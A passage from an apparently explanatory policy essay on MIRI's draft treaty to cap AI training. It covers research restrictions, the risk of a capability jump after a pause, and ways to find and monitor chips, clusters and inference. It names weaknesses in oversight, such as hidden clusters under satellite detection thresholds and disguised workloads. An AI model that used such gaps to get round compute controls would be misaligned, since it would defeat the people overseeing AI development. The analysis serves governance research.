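In response, MIRI's draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

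Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argue that a cap fails without them. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. A breakthrough could make the cap useless with little warning, and an entirely different kind of AI might need few chips from the start. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The example suggests that a strict cap alone could last somewhat longer than that, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind.

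A government could instead lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel do this, using broad tests to detect when models reach a known level of performance with less computation. This avoids policing ideas, but if methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. A week of training on 16 H100s could then exceed the cap, so inspectors would have to look for very small clusters.

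Enforcing limits on research would be difficult too. The MIRI draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking their employment, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. It argues that this is feasible because the top AI companies have only roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government with no secret programme might be unable to prove that it has none without opening its classified sites. The test ban's negotiators chose not to prohibit preparations for a nuclear test, and research on algorithms is even harder to observe than those preparations.

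AI models could also do the research, as Anthropic says Claude already does in part. Tracking people would then achieve much less.

Another objection is that caps would restrict scientific freedom. The draft's closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret even if a private citizen discovers it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. Knowledge of AI is already far more widespread than knowledge of bomb design was in 1946. A less restrictive precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments. However, voluntary rules would not bind a government or company that wanted to go ahead.

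The draft would also concentrate power. The United States and China would run the governing council, each with a veto, and their inspectors could withhold approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Governments could also abuse the draft's powers for tracking researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people, which would be worse. That reply depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect, and someone who doubts this would see little to justify the new surveillance powers. The draft includes some protections, such as asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

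### Would a pause store up a later jump?

A common objection to pausing AI is that chips and ideas would keep accumulating. When the pause ended, developers could use all of them at once and leap past several generations of models. At the recent trend of fivefold yearly growth in training compute, and with efficiency improving threefold, the combined gain is a factor of 15 a year. After a three-year pause, the largest possible run would then be more powerful than the largest before the pause by the following factors:

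| What keeps improving during the pause | Factor after three years |
|---|---|
| Chip supply and methods | 3,375 |
| Chip supply only | 125 |
| Methods only | 27 |
| Neither | 1 |

Development would also reach a factor of 3,375 after three years without a pause, so the objection is about losing the intermediate steps, which let people learn from each generation's failures. The fivefold growth is also probably too high an estimate for a pause, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large training runs.

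The MIRI draft addresses both sources of the jump by restricting research and letting the governing council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, with enough for replacements and modest growth. Governments could also end a pause gradually by raising the cap in small steps. A sudden collapse of the treaty would be more dangerous, because a country could quickly start a large training run on existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and dismantling the industry that makes them could extend the warning time before such a run to a decade or more. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of today's AI, so their plan leaves some risk of a jump.

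Domestic politics could increase that risk. Armed services might support a cap on AI only if their country stayed ready to resume large training runs, a condition similar to the one the Joint Chiefs set for the 1963 test ban. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, much as countries rushed to conduct large nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit.

### Finding hidden chips

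A cap on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they estimate that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because facilities that large need unusual cooling equipment. In one study, a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

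A wide range of clusters would be large enough to break these limits but too small for satellites to find. At the efficiency assumed for 16 H100s, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI cap in 12 days, and a cluster of 100 in about four months. Inspectors would have to find such clusters through sales records, informants and intelligence services. Tracking new chips is much easier, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and their main components.

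### Monitoring what chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses several methods:

| Method | What it could observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, types of chip, network traffic and power | Omit privately owned chips and work split among providers |
| Programs that classify workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training, with 95% accuracy in one set of trials | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
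| Customer identity checks | Who rents the chips and for what stated purpose | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity | Cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
| Meters built into chips | The number of operations performed | No working prototypes |

Meters on the chips would come closest to measuring what the cap limits, and one design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into wide use. If efficiency improves as fast as the high estimate, a cap could fail before the meters were ready.

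Inspectors could also limit the speed of the links between chips, since current training methods need much faster links than inference does. DeepSeek trained V3 despite the H800's slower links, so a treaty would need to set the limit well below the H800's speed. Better methods for training over slow links would make this limit less effective, so the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods.

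Monitoring inference would be even harder. Barnett argues that it becomes necessary once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another that could. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so clusters too small for MIRI's register could run it. Deleting the model would not remove the need for monitoring, because the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and no one has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

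Inspectors could look for prohibited uses, such as AI research or work on biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Most of that technology depends on the company cooperating, and none of the 20 was adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules, which is the case a treaty between rival governments would have to address.

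The MIRI draft could leave inference mostly unrestricted because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence in August 2025. Anthropic's figures for Claude from a year later make that assumption much harder to defend. If current models can already do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty signed now would have to provide for monitoring inference from the start.
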